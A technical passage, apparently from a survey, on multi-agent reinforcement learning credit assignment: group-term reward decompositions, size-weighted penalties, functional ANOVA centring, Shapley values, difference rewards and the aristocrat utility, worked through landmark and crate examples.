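The mean squared error is the same at $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$, and the rule accepts 99 per cent of the steps in both cases. But at $p=0.9$ the team reward is almost always 1, and the fit explains little of the variation in it. The unexplained share of the variation is $p/(2-p)$ in this game. It is best to calculate this share on recent records, because it can rise as the agents improve.

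Noise also leaves variance unexplained. In a two-agent test by Deshmukh and colleagues, the additive fit explained 71 per cent of the variance on new records when the reward was additive, and 18 per cent when it was pure parity. In the parity case, agents trained on the fitted rewards also did worse than agents trained on the plain team reward. Noise and a small sample accounted for the unexplained 29 per cent in the additive case. One can measure the noise separately by repeating the same joint action several times and seeing how much the reward varies. If the model's errors on new records vary much more than that, even after fitting on plenty of data, the agents probably interact.

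The average error can also be small when the error on a rare but important case is large. In the Climb game of Castellini and colleagues, the additive model's mean squared error was 0.58 over all joint actions and 52 on the best joint action. It therefore helps to group the errors by situation, such as how many agents are at the same landmark or how far apart they are. If the errors grow when agents meet, a team reward below the prediction suggests overlap, and one above it suggests complementarity. In the landmark game at $p=0.1$, the reward is 0.81 below the prediction whenever the agents share the landmark. This happens only about five times in 500 records, so a small sample may contain no such case.

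With two options per agent, one can also estimate the mixed difference $D$ from the errors. Each error equals $D(x_1-p_1)(x_2-p_2)$, so regressing the errors on that product gives $D$. With 1,000 records at $p=0.1$ and reward noise of standard deviation 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, which is small enough to detect the landmark game's $D$ of $-1$.

Another sign of interaction is that the local rewards drift during training. If the reward is additive and the records cover enough combinations of actions, the fitted value of a switch stays the same apart from noise, whatever the policy. We can fit early and late records separately and compare the fitted values. In the landmark game, the value of being on the landmark would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. Drift can also occur without interaction, if the network is still training or the agents nearly always act alike in the records.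 To rule out those causes, one can train both fits to convergence and check that the agents vary their actions independently in each period.

Mixing old and new records can hide the drift. Suppose half the stored records come from early play, with $p=0.1$, and half from late play, with $p=0.9$. The agents act independently within each half, but in the combined data they are both on the landmark or both off it 82 per cent of the time. The formula for independent agents no longer applies, and least squares predicts rewards of 0.09, 0.59 and 1.09 for zero, one and two agents on the landmark. The prediction for two agents is almost right, but the fit credits each agent with 0.5 for being on the landmark, which is too little for early play and too much for late play.

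## Adding group terms and regularising them

When agents interact, the decomposition needs terms that depend on several agents at once. These terms make an exact fit possible, but they also make the individual terms unnecessary, so the model may predict every team reward correctly while its individual terms are all zero. To prevent this, Zohar and colleagues penalise the terms for larger groups of agents.

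### Terms for pairs and larger groups

A group term $r_I(s_I,a_I)$ depends on the states and actions of the agents in a set $I$. The model adds up the terms for all the groups it includes, single agents among them:

$$r(s,a)\approx\sum_I r_I(s_I,a_I)$$

The landmark game's formula, $r=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, is an exact fit of this kind. Its pair term subtracts 1 when both agents are on the landmark. If three agents can reach the landmark, the individual terms add up to 3 when all of them are on it and the three pair terms subtract 3. This leaves 0 instead of 1, so an exact fit also needs a triple term of $+1$.

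A fit that includes some group terms but leaves out the larger ones can make worse errors than the additive fit. In the earlier example, 15 agents are each on the landmark 1 per cent of the time, and the true reward is 1 whenever at least one of them is there. The best fit with individual and pair terms predicts 0.99 for one agent on the landmark and 1.11 for two, but 0.34 for three and about −77 for all 15. The additive fit predicts 13 for all 15.

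A model can rarely include a term for every group. Fifteen agents form 105 pairs, 455 triples and 32,767 groups in total. With ten options per agent, the individual terms need 150 numbers, the pair terms 10,500 and the triple terms 455,000. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth in a model of the team's Q-function by combining the agents' values through continued fractions, nested divisions whose depth limits how many agents an interaction can involve. The model's complexity grows only linearly with the number of agents, but the group effects all come from the same few weights, so one cannot fit or penalise them separately.

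Zohar and colleagues instead use a graph of which agents can affect each other. In their navigation task, each agent has to stay within a fixed distance of its starting point, and two agents are neighbours if their regions overlap. Suppose 15 couriers work along a street and each region overlaps only with the next one. Only 14 pairs can meet, so 14 pair terms are enough. LOMAQ includes more terms than this. It has one for every group that can be drawn from an agent and its neighbours, including single agents, which comes to 55 for the street. In a crowd where everyone can meet everyone, the graph doesn't reduce the number of terms. The graph also has to be known in advance and stay fixed, which Zohar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

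If the agents are interchangeable, one network can compute the terms for all the pairs and another can compute those for all the triples. This reduces the number of weights but not the number of terms to evaluate at each step.

### Larger groups do not always help

Castellini and colleagues tested pair and triple terms on their six-agent games, using all 15 pairs, all 20 triples, or only a few randomly chosen groups. In Dispersion, where the reward is the size of the smaller of two groups, the model with all pairs ranked the joint actions almost perfectly. If $k$ agents choose one action, $k(6-k)$ pairs choose different actions, and this number rises and falls with the team reward. Splitting the team into three random pairs was not enough, since most of the pairs that choose different actions then share no term.

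The results for Climb and Platonia were less encouraging. Under uniformly random play, least squares gives these predictions:

| Joint action | True reward | Individual terms only | With pairs | With triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb: all six choose action 0 | 6 | −1.2 | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| Climb: nobody chooses action 0 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Platonia: exactly one agent sends | 6 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
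| Platonia: nobody sends | 0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

In Climb, the trained model with all pairs found the best joint action, but the one with all triples gave that action a negative value. The pair model succeeds mostly by luck. Its prediction is a quadratic function of the number of agents choosing action 0. The true reward is 3 when that number is zero and 0 when it is between one and five, so the fitted curve falls and then rises again. Only one of the 729 joint actions, the best one, has all six agents choosing action 0, and the curve happens to be high there. Adding triples allows a cubic curve, which fits the common cases more closely but drops at six.

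In Platonia, no grouping that Castellini and colleagues tried could identify the best joint action. Models with group terms therefore still need to be checked for errors on rare but important outcomes.

### How the individual terms can vanish

The models with all pairs in these experiments had no individual terms at all, and this cost them no accuracy. A pair term can reproduce anything that its members' individual terms could. Given any fit, we can set

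$$r_{12}'=r_{12}+r_1+r_2,\qquad r_1'=r_2'=0$$

and every prediction stays the same. With individual terms alone, only constants could move between agents. Now an agent's entire local reward can move into a pair term, and no amount of data can rule this out.

Zohar and colleagues added a pair term without a penalty in their test with two agents and one landmark. The model then predicted the team reward correctly, including the shared landmark that the additive model had got wrong, but both individual terms were zero. Every split that adds up exactly to the team reward has the same squared error, so the split the model learns depends on the networks' starting weights and the details of training.

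This matters if the individual terms are supposed to guide the agents. A rule that divides each group term equally among its members would give both agents half the team reward, which is the signal the split was meant to replace. It matters less if the credit rule uses only the model's total prediction, because every exact split gives the same total.

Individual terms of zero can be correct, though. In the crate game, a robot that helps alone earns nothing, so a model that puts the whole reward in the pair term describes the task well.

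### A penalty that grows with group size

The remedy in LOMAQ is to add a penalty to the squared error:

$$\lambda\sum_I w(|I|)\,\big|r_I(s_I,a_I)\big|$$

Here $|I|$ is the number of agents in the group, $w$ is a weight that grows with $|I|$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty on a reward of a given size is therefore larger in a pair term than in an individual term.

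With $\lambda=0.0001$ and $w(2)=1$, the individual terms in the two-agent test became informative again, and the pair term described what changed when both agents were present. Such a small penalty can be enough because all the exact fits have zero squared error, so it only has to break the tie between them. If the individual terms stay at $x_1$ and $x_2$, the penalty shrinks the pair term of −1 by only 0.00005.

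This plot is the only direct evidence for the size-weighted penalty. Zohar and colleagues do not give the value of $w(1)$ used in the plot, compare penalty strengths, or report whether agents learn better from the resulting rewards. Their 15-agent experiments used only individual terms, so they did not test the penalty.

They also do not analyse which split the penalty selects. For the landmark game, we can derive the split from the definitions if we assume that each term is a table, the fit is exact, and each agent is independently on the landmark with probability $p$.

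Start with a penalty on the pair term only, and let $e_{jk}$ be the pair term's value when $x_1=j$ and $x_2=k$. The individual terms cancel in the mixed difference, so the pair term has to supply all of it:

$$e_{11}-e_{10}-e_{01}+e_{00}=-1$$

The average penalty is proportional to the sum of the $|e_{jk}|$, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. A change of 1 in any of the four values satisfies the equation, so the cheapest solution puts the whole interaction in the rarest outcome:

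- If $p$ is below ½, the rarest outcome is both agents on the landmark. The pair term is −1 there and 0 elsewhere, and $r_i=x_i$, apart from constants that can move between the agents.
- If $p$ is above ½, the rarest outcome is nobody on the landmark. The pair term is −1 there, and the individual terms are flat, with a sum of 1 whatever the agents do.

The individual terms are therefore the additive fit with the smallest average absolute error, whereas ordinary regression minimises the squared error. The absolute-error fit is exact in the three more common outcomes and has an error of 1 in the rarest. Least squares spreads the error over all four, which is why its reward for being on the landmark is $1-p$. With the absolute penalty, that reward stays at 1 until $p$ reaches ½ and then jumps to 0.

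### When individual terms carry a penalty too

The formula in LOMAQ also covers the individual terms, with weight $w(1)$. Four exact solutions then matter:

| Solution | Individual terms | Pair term | Average penalty, divided by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the pair | 0 | 1 if anyone is on the landmark | $w(2)\,p(2-p)$ |
| Shared credit | $x_i/2$ | ½ if exactly one agent is there | $w(1)\,p+w(2)\,p(1-p)$ |
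| Full credit | $x_i$ | −1 if both are there | $2w(1)\,p+w(2)\,p^2$ |
| Flat | ½ always | −1 if nobody is there | $w(1)+w(2)(1-p)^2$ |

Full credit is cheaper than putting everything in the pair term only if

$$w(2)>\frac{w(1)}{1-p}$$

At $p=0.1$, the pair weight has to be at least 1.11 times the individual weight. But full credit must also be cheaper than shared credit, which requires $p$ below ½ and

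$$w(2)>\frac{w(1)}{1-2p}$$

This condition is stricter, requiring the ratio to exceed 1.25 at $p=0.1$ and 5 at $p=0.4$. If $w(2)$ is only slightly larger than $w(1)$, shared credit has the smallest penalty, and if $w(2)$ is smaller than $w(1)$, everything goes into the pair term. The penalty is a convex function of the individual terms, and checking its slopes confirms that no other split has a smaller penalty than the best of these four.

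Giving agent 1 a reward of 0.9 for being on the landmark and agent 2 a reward of 0.1 produces the same loss as splitting the credit equally, and so does any other division that sums to 1. A shared reward network would make the two rewards equal, but with separate networks the division is arbitrary.

Zohar and colleagues describe weights that grow in proportion to group size, so that $w(2)=2w(1)$. An agent's reward for being on the landmark is then as follows:

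| $p$ | Additive fit | Penalty on the pair term only | Penalty with $w(2)=2w(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | ½ if shared equally |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | ½ if shared equally |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty therefore restores useful individual terms when the agents rarely meet, as in early training, but the rewards still change with the policy. As $p$ rises, the individual rewards drop in steps, and above $p=¾$ they no longer depend on what the agents do. Neural networks may not find exactly the solution with the smallest penalty, but the table shows which solutions the penalty favours.

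### Fitting individual terms first

One alternative is to fit the individual terms alone, keep them fixed, and then fit the pair terms to the residual. In the landmark game, each agent's reward for being at the landmark is then $1-p$, and the pair term is the residual, $-(x_1-p)(x_2-p)$. The individual terms cannot collapse because they are fitted before any pair term exists.

*Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) describes one such method, GAMI-Net, which predicts an outcome from many variables. It trains a small network for each variable, then trains networks for selected pairs on the remaining errors, and finally retrains all of them together. Retraining could move individual effects into the pair terms again, so *GAMI-Net* (2020) adds a "marginal clarity" penalty that keeps each pair term nearly orthogonal to the individual terms of its two variables,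 meaning that their average product is close to zero.

This penalty alone would not prevent a collapse. If the individual terms are zero, their product with any pair term is also zero, so the collapsed solution has no penalty. The method therefore depends on starting with well-fitted individual terms.

Another GAMI-Net rule limits the number of pairs by excluding any pair in which neither member has an individual effect. This could exclude pairs that matter to a team. In the parity game with evenly mixed play, neither driver has an individual effect, so the rule would exclude the pair term that explains the entire reward.

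### Centring the pair terms

We can also fit the model without constraining its terms, then separate them afterwards. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) defines a pure interaction as the part of an effect that no smaller set of variables can explain. Functional ANOVA splits a function into such parts, and requires each pair term to average zero over either agent's options while the other agent's option stays fixed.

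Their algorithm subtracts any average that is not zero from the pair term and adds it to an individual term, so the predictions do not change. Take the collapsed landmark model with $p=½$, where the pair term is the whole reward table:

1. The pair term averages 0.5 when agent 1 is off the landmark and 1 when it is on. Moving these averages to agent 1 leaves −0.5 and 0.5 in the first row of the table and two zeros in the second.
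2. The columns now average −0.25 and 0.25. Moving these to agent 2 leaves a pair term of −0.25 when the agents make the same choice and 0.25 when they make different ones.
3. Agent 1's term averages 0.75, which becomes a separate constant. Each agent's term is then −0.25 off the landmark and 0.25 on it.

Being on the landmark is now worth 0.5, as in the additive fit. The remaining pair term is the parity game multiplied by −0.25. The crate game has the same pair term with the opposite sign, so overlap and complementarity differ only in sign once the individual effects are removed. One pass is enough for evenly mixed records. If the agents' choices are correlated, more passes are needed, although in simulations almost all of the change happened in the first one.

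Lengerich and colleagues found that this step can completely change how a model looks. In a model of Californian house prices, the raw term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification fixed this. They also tested a method that fits individual terms first, as GAMI-Net does. Its pair terms still contained some individual effects, most visibly for a blood measurement in a model of deaths in intensive care. Fitting in stages therefore doesn't guarantee that pair terms are free of individual effects, so centring is still worth doing afterwards.

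Centring prevents the collapse but not the drift, because the averages depend on the records. At $p=0.9$ the centred individual reward is 0.1, the same as in the additive fit.

Biologists can get around this by measuring every effect from a fixed reference sequence, one of the conventions described in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies models that predict the activity of a DNA or protein sequence from the characters at each position, and these positions correspond to agents in a team. For a team, the reference could be everyone idle. Each individual term is then the change in the team reward when that agent alone acts, and the pair term is the change when both act minus the sum of their individual terms. In the landmark game this gives $r_i=x_i$ and a pair term of −1 when both are present, whatever the value of $p$.

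For a reward with a natural idle option, this seems the best choice, because the individual terms keep the same meaning throughout training. But it requires accurate predictions near the reference. At $p=0.9$, only one record in a hundred has nobody on the landmark, so noise in those few records affects every individual term.

Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026) report in *Gaugefixer* that the direct calculation becomes impractical above about ten thousand parameters. A pair model for 15 agents with ten options each has 10,651. Their software avoids this limit by working through one position at a time, and it handles millions of parameters in seconds.

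### Ridge and dropout

Ridge regression, which penalises squares instead of absolute values, also selects a single split. With one record of each joint choice in the landmark game and a very small penalty, it gives each agent ⅓ for being on the landmark, compared with ½ in the additive fit. The missing sixth is in the pair term, so the individual terms are too small, though not zero.

The loss is greater in large teams, because an agent belongs to more pairs and squaring makes it cheap to spread an effect over many terms. With $n$ agents, $A$ options each, a term for every pair and evenly mixed records, an individual term keeps only

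$$\frac{A}{A+n-1}$$

of the agent's average effect. For two options this is ⅔ in a team of two and ⅛ in a team of 15.

Penalising larger groups more heavily helps. Posfai and colleagues analyse squared penalties whose weight is multiplied by a constant factor for each extra position in a term. If the factor is zero, everything ends up in the largest term. As the factor grows without limit, the decomposition approaches functional ANOVA. Plain ridge lies in between. They also warn that applying a squared penalty during fitting changes the predictions, whereas rearranging the terms afterwards does not.

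The absolute penalty in LOMAQ has an advantage here. Suppose the team reward is a sum of non-negative individual contributions. If every contribution stays in its individual term, the penalty is $w(1)$ times the average team reward. Using any group terms makes the penalty larger if their weights are larger than $w(1)$, because the absolute values of the terms must sum to at least the team reward. Spreading an effect over many pairs therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, however large the team.

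Dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs to zero during training, also shrinks the effects of larger groups more. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) show in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that if each input is dropped with probability $q$, an effect that multiplies $k$ inputs together is scaled by $(1-q)^k$. They found that two other common methods, penalising a network's weights and stopping training early, don't specifically target interactions.

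Dropout shrinks real interactions as well as false ones, and more data does not correct this. If we drop each agent's input in the landmark game with probability 0.2, the model learns to predict 0.8 for one agent on the landmark and 0.96 for two, when both should be 1. In a text-classification test where one category depended on added features, the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one such feature to 0.125 with three. Dropout is therefore more useful for suppressing groups that probably don't interact than for dividing a known interaction.

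### Pair terms in a parity game

Deshmukh and colleagues give the clearest evidence that pair terms can improve learning. Their XOR game is the parity game with four actions per agent, where two choices match if their numbers are both even or both odd. The second agent sees the first one's choice before acting, and the team reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They also tested mixtures of this reward and an additive one.

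The additive version of COSAC has eight indicators, one for each action of each agent. The extended version adds 16 more, one for each pair of actions, and fits all 24 with the same ridge regression. It needs no extra plays or reward evaluations.

They first generated 200 games, each with a fixed random policy, and fitted both versions to the same 64 plays. The table shows how well the fits explained new plays, and the mean squared error in the second agent's credit:

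| Interaction's share of the noiseless reward's variance | $R^2$, additive | $R^2$, with pairs | Credit error, additive | Credit error, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.707 | 0.682 | 0.026 | 0.099 |
| 10% | 0.542 | 0.560 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| 50% | 0.286 | 0.479 | 0.452 | 0.206 |
| 90% | 0.165 | 0.557 | 0.998 | 0.366 |
| 100% | 0.184 | 0.643 | 1.742 | 0.643 |

On pure parity, the pair terms more than tripled $R^2$, which noise limits to about 0.8. The first agent's credit error also fell, from 0.240 to 0.106. When the reward was additive, the 16 unnecessary indicators almost quadrupled the second agent's credit error, because the model fitted some of the noise. But even when interactions made up only 10 per cent of the variance, adding the pair terms slightly improved both measures.

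Deshmukh and colleagues then trained agents with the same number of reward evaluations for every method and repeated each run with 100 random seeds. They measured regret, the gap between the reward the team earned and the best possible, averaged over training:

| Method | Additive reward | Pure parity |
|---|---|---|
| COSAC, individual terms only | 0.160 | 0.144 |
| COSAC with pair terms | 0.183 | 0.084 |
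| Same team reward for every agent | 0.215 | 0.104 |
| C3, which replays parts of the task | 0.460 | 0.274 |

On pure parity, COSAC without pair terms did worse than the plain team reward, but with them it did best of all. When the reward was additive, COSAC had somewhat more regret with pair terms than without, a small difference relative to the variation between seeds, and it still did better than the plain team reward. In a small team, including a pair term is therefore safer when nobody knows whether the two agents interact.

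This experiment does not test the size-weighted penalty. The ridge penalty weighted all terms equally, and the credit came from the complete fitted table, so the division between individual and pair terms didn't matter. The experiment also involved only one pair, whose 16 joint actions each appeared four times on average in the 64 plays.

Data are much scarcer in larger teams, where Deshmukh and colleagues say that interaction terms can multiply quickly and need regularisation. Their team of four program-writing language models had up to eight groups of texts per agent, which gives up to 32 indicators for single groups and 384 for pairs. Each programming task provided only 360 plays in all of training, so many pairs of text groups may have appeared once or never. The researchers compared the version that has pair terms against only one method, which gives every agent the same score, so the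 comparison doesn't show how much the pair terms contributed.

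## Turning shared reward into one agent's credit

A model with group terms predicts the team reward, but each agent learns from a single number. A credit rule computes that number from the team reward or from a model of it. The common rules agree when the reward is additive, but they can lead an agent to opposite choices when agents' contributions overlap.

### Dividing group terms equally

LOMAQ divides each group term equally among the group's members:

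$$c_i=\sum_{I\ni i}\frac{r_I(s_I,a_I)}{|I|}$$

Each of a group's $|I|$ members receives $1/|I|$ of the group's term, so the credits add up to the predicted team reward. The formula above sums only over groups that contain agent $i$, which is presumably what Zohar and colleagues intended. As written, their formula sums over every group drawn from agent $i$ and its neighbours, including groups without agent $i$. Two neighbouring agents would then each receive both individual terms in full, and the credits would add up to more than the predicted team reward.

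The credits depend on how the model splits the reward. Suppose agent 1 is on the landmark and agent 2 is elsewhere. All three models in this table predict the correct team reward of 1:

| How the model splits the landmark reward | Credit for agent 1 | Credit for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual terms $x_i$, pair term −1 when both are there | 1 | 0 |
| Terms centred for evenly mixed play, constant shared equally | 0.75 | 0.25 |
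| Everything in the pair term | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agent 2 did nothing for the team here, and only the first model gives it no credit.

### The Shapley value

Game theory has a standard way to divide what a group earns. Let $v(S)$ be the team reward if the agents in $S$ act as they do now and everyone else is absent, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. Imagine that the $n$ agents join one at a time in a random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average increase in the reward when it joins:

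$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the whole team. When both agents stand on the landmark, whoever joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2025) lists the four requirements that characterise the Shapley value. The credits sum to the team reward, an agent that never changes the reward gets nothing, interchangeable agents get the same credit, and when two rewards are added, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

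Equal division gives the Shapley value if the group terms are Harsanyi dividends. A group's dividend is what it earns beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

$$\Delta(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}\Delta(T)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

For two agents, the pair's dividend is $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})$, which is the mixed difference with "absent" as option 0. With both agents on the landmark, the dividends are 1 for each agent and −1 for the pair. These are the group terms we get by measuring every effect from a reference in which both agents are idle.

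Czarnecki and colleagues derive the link from the four requirements:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta(S)}{|S|}$$

This follows from the random order in which agents join. The team reward is a sum of terms $\Delta(S)$, one for each group $S$, and each term is added when the last member of its group joins. Every member is equally likely to be last, so each member's expected credit from that term is $\Delta(S)/|S|$. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) proves the same fraction algebraically by counting orders, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) credits the result to Harsanyi (1963).

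A Shapley value therefore depends on what "absent" means. The centred terms in the table also give a Shapley value, but with an absent agent replaced by one that picks its option at random. Agent 2 then gets less credit than agent 1 because staying away is worse than its average behaviour, and its credit is positive only because it includes a share of the constant.

### Difference rewards and the aristocrat utility

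The difference reward compares the team reward with what it would have been without agent $i$:

$$D_i=r(s,a)-r\big((s_{-i},c^s),(a_{-i},c^a)\big)$$

Here $s_{-i}$ and $a_{-i}$ are the other agents' states and actions, and $c^s$ and $c^a$ are a default state and action for agent $i$. Some versions replace only the action. If the default means that agent $i$ is absent, $D_i$ is the sum of the full dividends of all groups that contain agent $i$. The sum of all agents' difference rewards therefore counts a pair's dividend twice and a triple's three times. For two agents, this sum is lower than the team reward if their contributions overlap and higher if they need each other.

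In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari study all credits of the form $r-h$, where $r$ is the team reward and $h$ can depend on the other agents but not on agent $i$. Switching agent $i$'s action leaves $h$ unchanged, so the credit changes by exactly as much as the team reward. Setting $h=0$ gives the team reward itself, which varies with everything the teammates do. A good $h$ removes much of that variation.

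Under some approximations, they find that the best $h$ is the average team reward over agent $i$'s own possible actions. The resulting credit is the aristocrat utility:

$$A_i=r(s,a)-\sum_b \pi_i(b\mid s)\,r\big(s,(b,a_{-i})\big)$$

The agent's credit under this rule is positive when its action did better than its average action would have, given what its teammates did. The rule's name loosely reflects this comparison with the average, according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer introduced the rule in 2001, according to an Oregon State University publication list.

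Wolpert and colleagues tested difference rewards on packing 20 items into as few bins as possible, with one agent choosing the bin for each item. After 200 steps, agents with difference rewards used 3.3 bins on average, and agents that all received the team reward used 7.8. The packing came within one bin of the best result in 72 per cent of runs with difference rewards and in no runs with the team reward.

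The default matters in practice even though it never changes the ranking of an agent's actions. In another test, each agent picked three of four music formats. A default of "all formats" worked far better than a default of "no formats", which is closer to removing the agent. The credits under the two defaults differ only by an amount that depends on the other agents, but that amount can add a lot of noise.

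### Two landmarks

Suppose the team earns 1 if anyone stands on landmark A and another 0.4 if anyone stands on landmark B. Agent 2 is already on A, so agent 1 should go to B. The table shows agent 1's credit under each rule, assuming for the aristocrat utility that it picks each landmark half the time:

| Agent 1's choice | Team reward | Equal division of dividends | Difference reward | Aristocrat utility |
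|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join agent 2 on A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Go to B | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Equal division makes A look better, although going there adds nothing. If both agents are on A, neither can raise its own credit by leaving, so agents that each maximise their own credit stay, and the team never earns the 1.4. This matters less for a method that still maximises the sum of the credits.

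The difference reward favours B by 0.4, which is the team's true gain. But when both agents are on A, each has a difference reward of 0, because removing either one alone leaves the team reward unchanged. The credits therefore sum to 0, although removing both agents would lose the full reward of 1. The difference reward also evaluates only one agent's change at a time. If both agents respond to it by moving to B, the team reward drops to 0.4.

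Equal division can also mislead agents that need each other. Suppose lifting a crate worth 1 takes two robots, and helping uses energy worth 0.6 for robot 1 but none for robot 2. If robot 2 helps, robot 1 can raise the team reward from 0 to 0.4 by helping too. Dividing the crate's value equally gives robot 1 $0.5-0.6=-0.1$ for helping, whereas its difference reward is 0.4. If neither robot is helping, however, robot 1's difference reward for starting alone is −0.6, so the difference reward does not solve the problem of starting cooperation.

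Could a cleverer rule produce credits that sum to the team reward and also rank each agent's actions correctly? Giving every agent $r/n$ does both, but this is the uninformative signal that credit is meant to replace. It also pays agents that do nothing. If we require an idle agent to get zero, the landmark game rules out every possible rule:

1. When agent 2 is on the landmark, agent 1 gets zero for staying away.
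2. Joining agent 2 leaves the team reward unchanged, so a correct ranking gives agent 1 zero for joining too.
3. The same argument gives agent 2 zero when both are there.
4. The credits then sum to 0, but the team reward is 1.

Therefore, no rule can have all of these properties. The Shapley value does not always give the correct ranking, difference rewards need not sum to the team reward, and equal shares of the team reward give credit to idle agents.

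A stricter requirement is that an agent's credit should change by exactly as much as the team reward when it switches actions. The credits must then have the form $r-h_i$, and for two agents they sum to $r$ only if

$$r(a_1,a_2)=h_1(a_2)+h_2(a_1)$$

This is an additive reward, so two agents can have both properties only when every mixed difference is zero. In larger teams, giving bystanders negative credit can sometimes make the credits sum correctly. If two of three robots lift a crate for a team reward of 1, credits of 1, 1 and −1 have the right sum, but the third robot is penalized for a lift it had no part in. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) pairs a similar tool from auction theory, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves transfer, with the baseline subtracted in reinforcement learning.

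For learning agents, the correct ranking seems more important than the sum, since nobody has to pay out the credits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*. They used Shapley's requirements to derive learning methods for teams that include agents outside the designer's control, and found that dropping some requirements improved performance in certain settings. One of their two methods drops the requirement that the credits sum to the team's value.

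The rules also differ in how many rewards they need. For one step of a team of 15 agents with five actions each:

| Rule | Rewards needed | Situations to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, exact | 32,768 | Every possible subset of the team |
| Difference reward | 16 | The full team, and the team without each agent |
| Aristocrat utility | 61 | The actual joint action, and each agent's four alternatives |
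| Gains in a fixed order | 15 | The first agent, the first two, and so on |

Recorded play contains only the reward for what the full team did. The Shapley value also needs rewards for smaller groups of agents, which have to come from a simulator, a known reward formula or a learned model. Averaging over a random sample of the orders in which agents can join the team takes less computation than using every order. The averaged credits still sum to the team reward, because the credits from each order do.

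### Subtracting a learned counterfactual

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Difference rewards policy gradients*, learn a model of the whole team reward. Their method, Dr.ReinforceR, trains one network $R_\psi(s,a)$ on the full state and joint action by ordinary regression, with no assumption that the reward is additive. The agent's credit at each step is then

$$r_t-\sum_b \pi_i(b\mid s_t)\,R_\psi\big(s_t,(b,a_{-i,t})\big)$$

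This is the aristocrat utility, with the recorded reward in the first term and the model's predictions in the second. Each agent then raises the probability of actions followed by high credit. The number of predictions grows only linearly with the number of actions the agent can choose from, because its teammates' actions stay fixed. Training requires the full state and every agent's actions, but the agents act without the model afterwards.

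Using the recorded reward makes the credit robust to a bad model. For example, the additive fit of the landmark game at $p=0.1$ predicts 0.91 with one agent on the landmark and 1.81 with two. Suppose agent 2 is on the landmark. If both terms came from this model, agent 1's difference reward for joining would be $1.81-0.91=0.9$, although joining adds nothing. With the recorded reward of 1, the subtracted average is $0.1\times1.81+0.9\times0.91=1$, so agent 1's credit is $1-1=0$ whether it joins or stays away, which is correct.

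In a one-step game, errors in the network can add noise but cannot bias the average update, because the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's chosen action. Castellini and colleagues claim that this also holds for longer tasks, but their proof has a gap. It assumes that the agent's current action does not affect the terms subtracted at later steps, although that action can change which states come later.

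Suppose agent 1 decides at step 1 whether to walk to an empty landmark. At step 2, the team earns 1 if agent 1 is at the landmark, whatever action it takes then. The calculation at step 2 varies agent 1's action but not its position, so agent 1 gets 0 credit whether it walked or not. More generally, the aristocrat utility at every later step averages zero whatever the agent does now, so the average update reflects only the immediate reward.

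Replacing the agent's state as well as its action solves this example, since the team would earn nothing without agent 1. If the teammates' behaviour doesn't depend on agent 1, its choices then don't affect the subtracted reward at any step. Another solution is to subtract within a learned Q-function, which includes later rewards. An earlier method, COMA, does this, but Castellini and colleagues point out that a Q-function is harder to learn because its targets keep changing. They report that their own method, tested on two grid-world games, can do significantly better than other policy-gradient methods, particularly with more agents. An update that looks only one step ahead can still work well if each step's reward already favours actions that are good in the long run.

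*Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that needs much less information. Each agent learns to predict the team reward from its own state and action, then subtracts its prediction for a fixed default from the actual team reward. The paper reports up to 98 per cent of the performance of exact difference rewards. But the subtracted prediction is the same whatever the teammates do at that step, so it cannot remove the noise they cause. The method therefore relies on the teammates' behaviour becoming stable.

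### Marginal gains in a fixed order

In symbols, the credit that Chen and colleagues give each drone for what it adds to those already planned is

$$\Delta r_i=r(\text{agents }1,\dots,i)-r(\text{agents }1,\dots,i-1)$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the credits sum to the team reward. This is another way to share the dividends: each group's dividend goes entirely to its last member in the fixed order. It solves the two-landmark example. Agent 1 plans first and takes A for a credit of 1. Agent 2 then prefers B, because it adds 0.4 there and nothing at A.

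The order in which agents plan can greatly affect the team's reward. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9, agent 1 can reach both landmarks, and agent 2 can reach only A. If agent 1 plans first, it takes A, which leaves nothing for agent 2, and the team earns 1. If agent 2 plans first, it takes A, agent 1 goes to B, and the team earns 1.9. As B's value approaches 1, the worse order earns close to half of the best possible reward.

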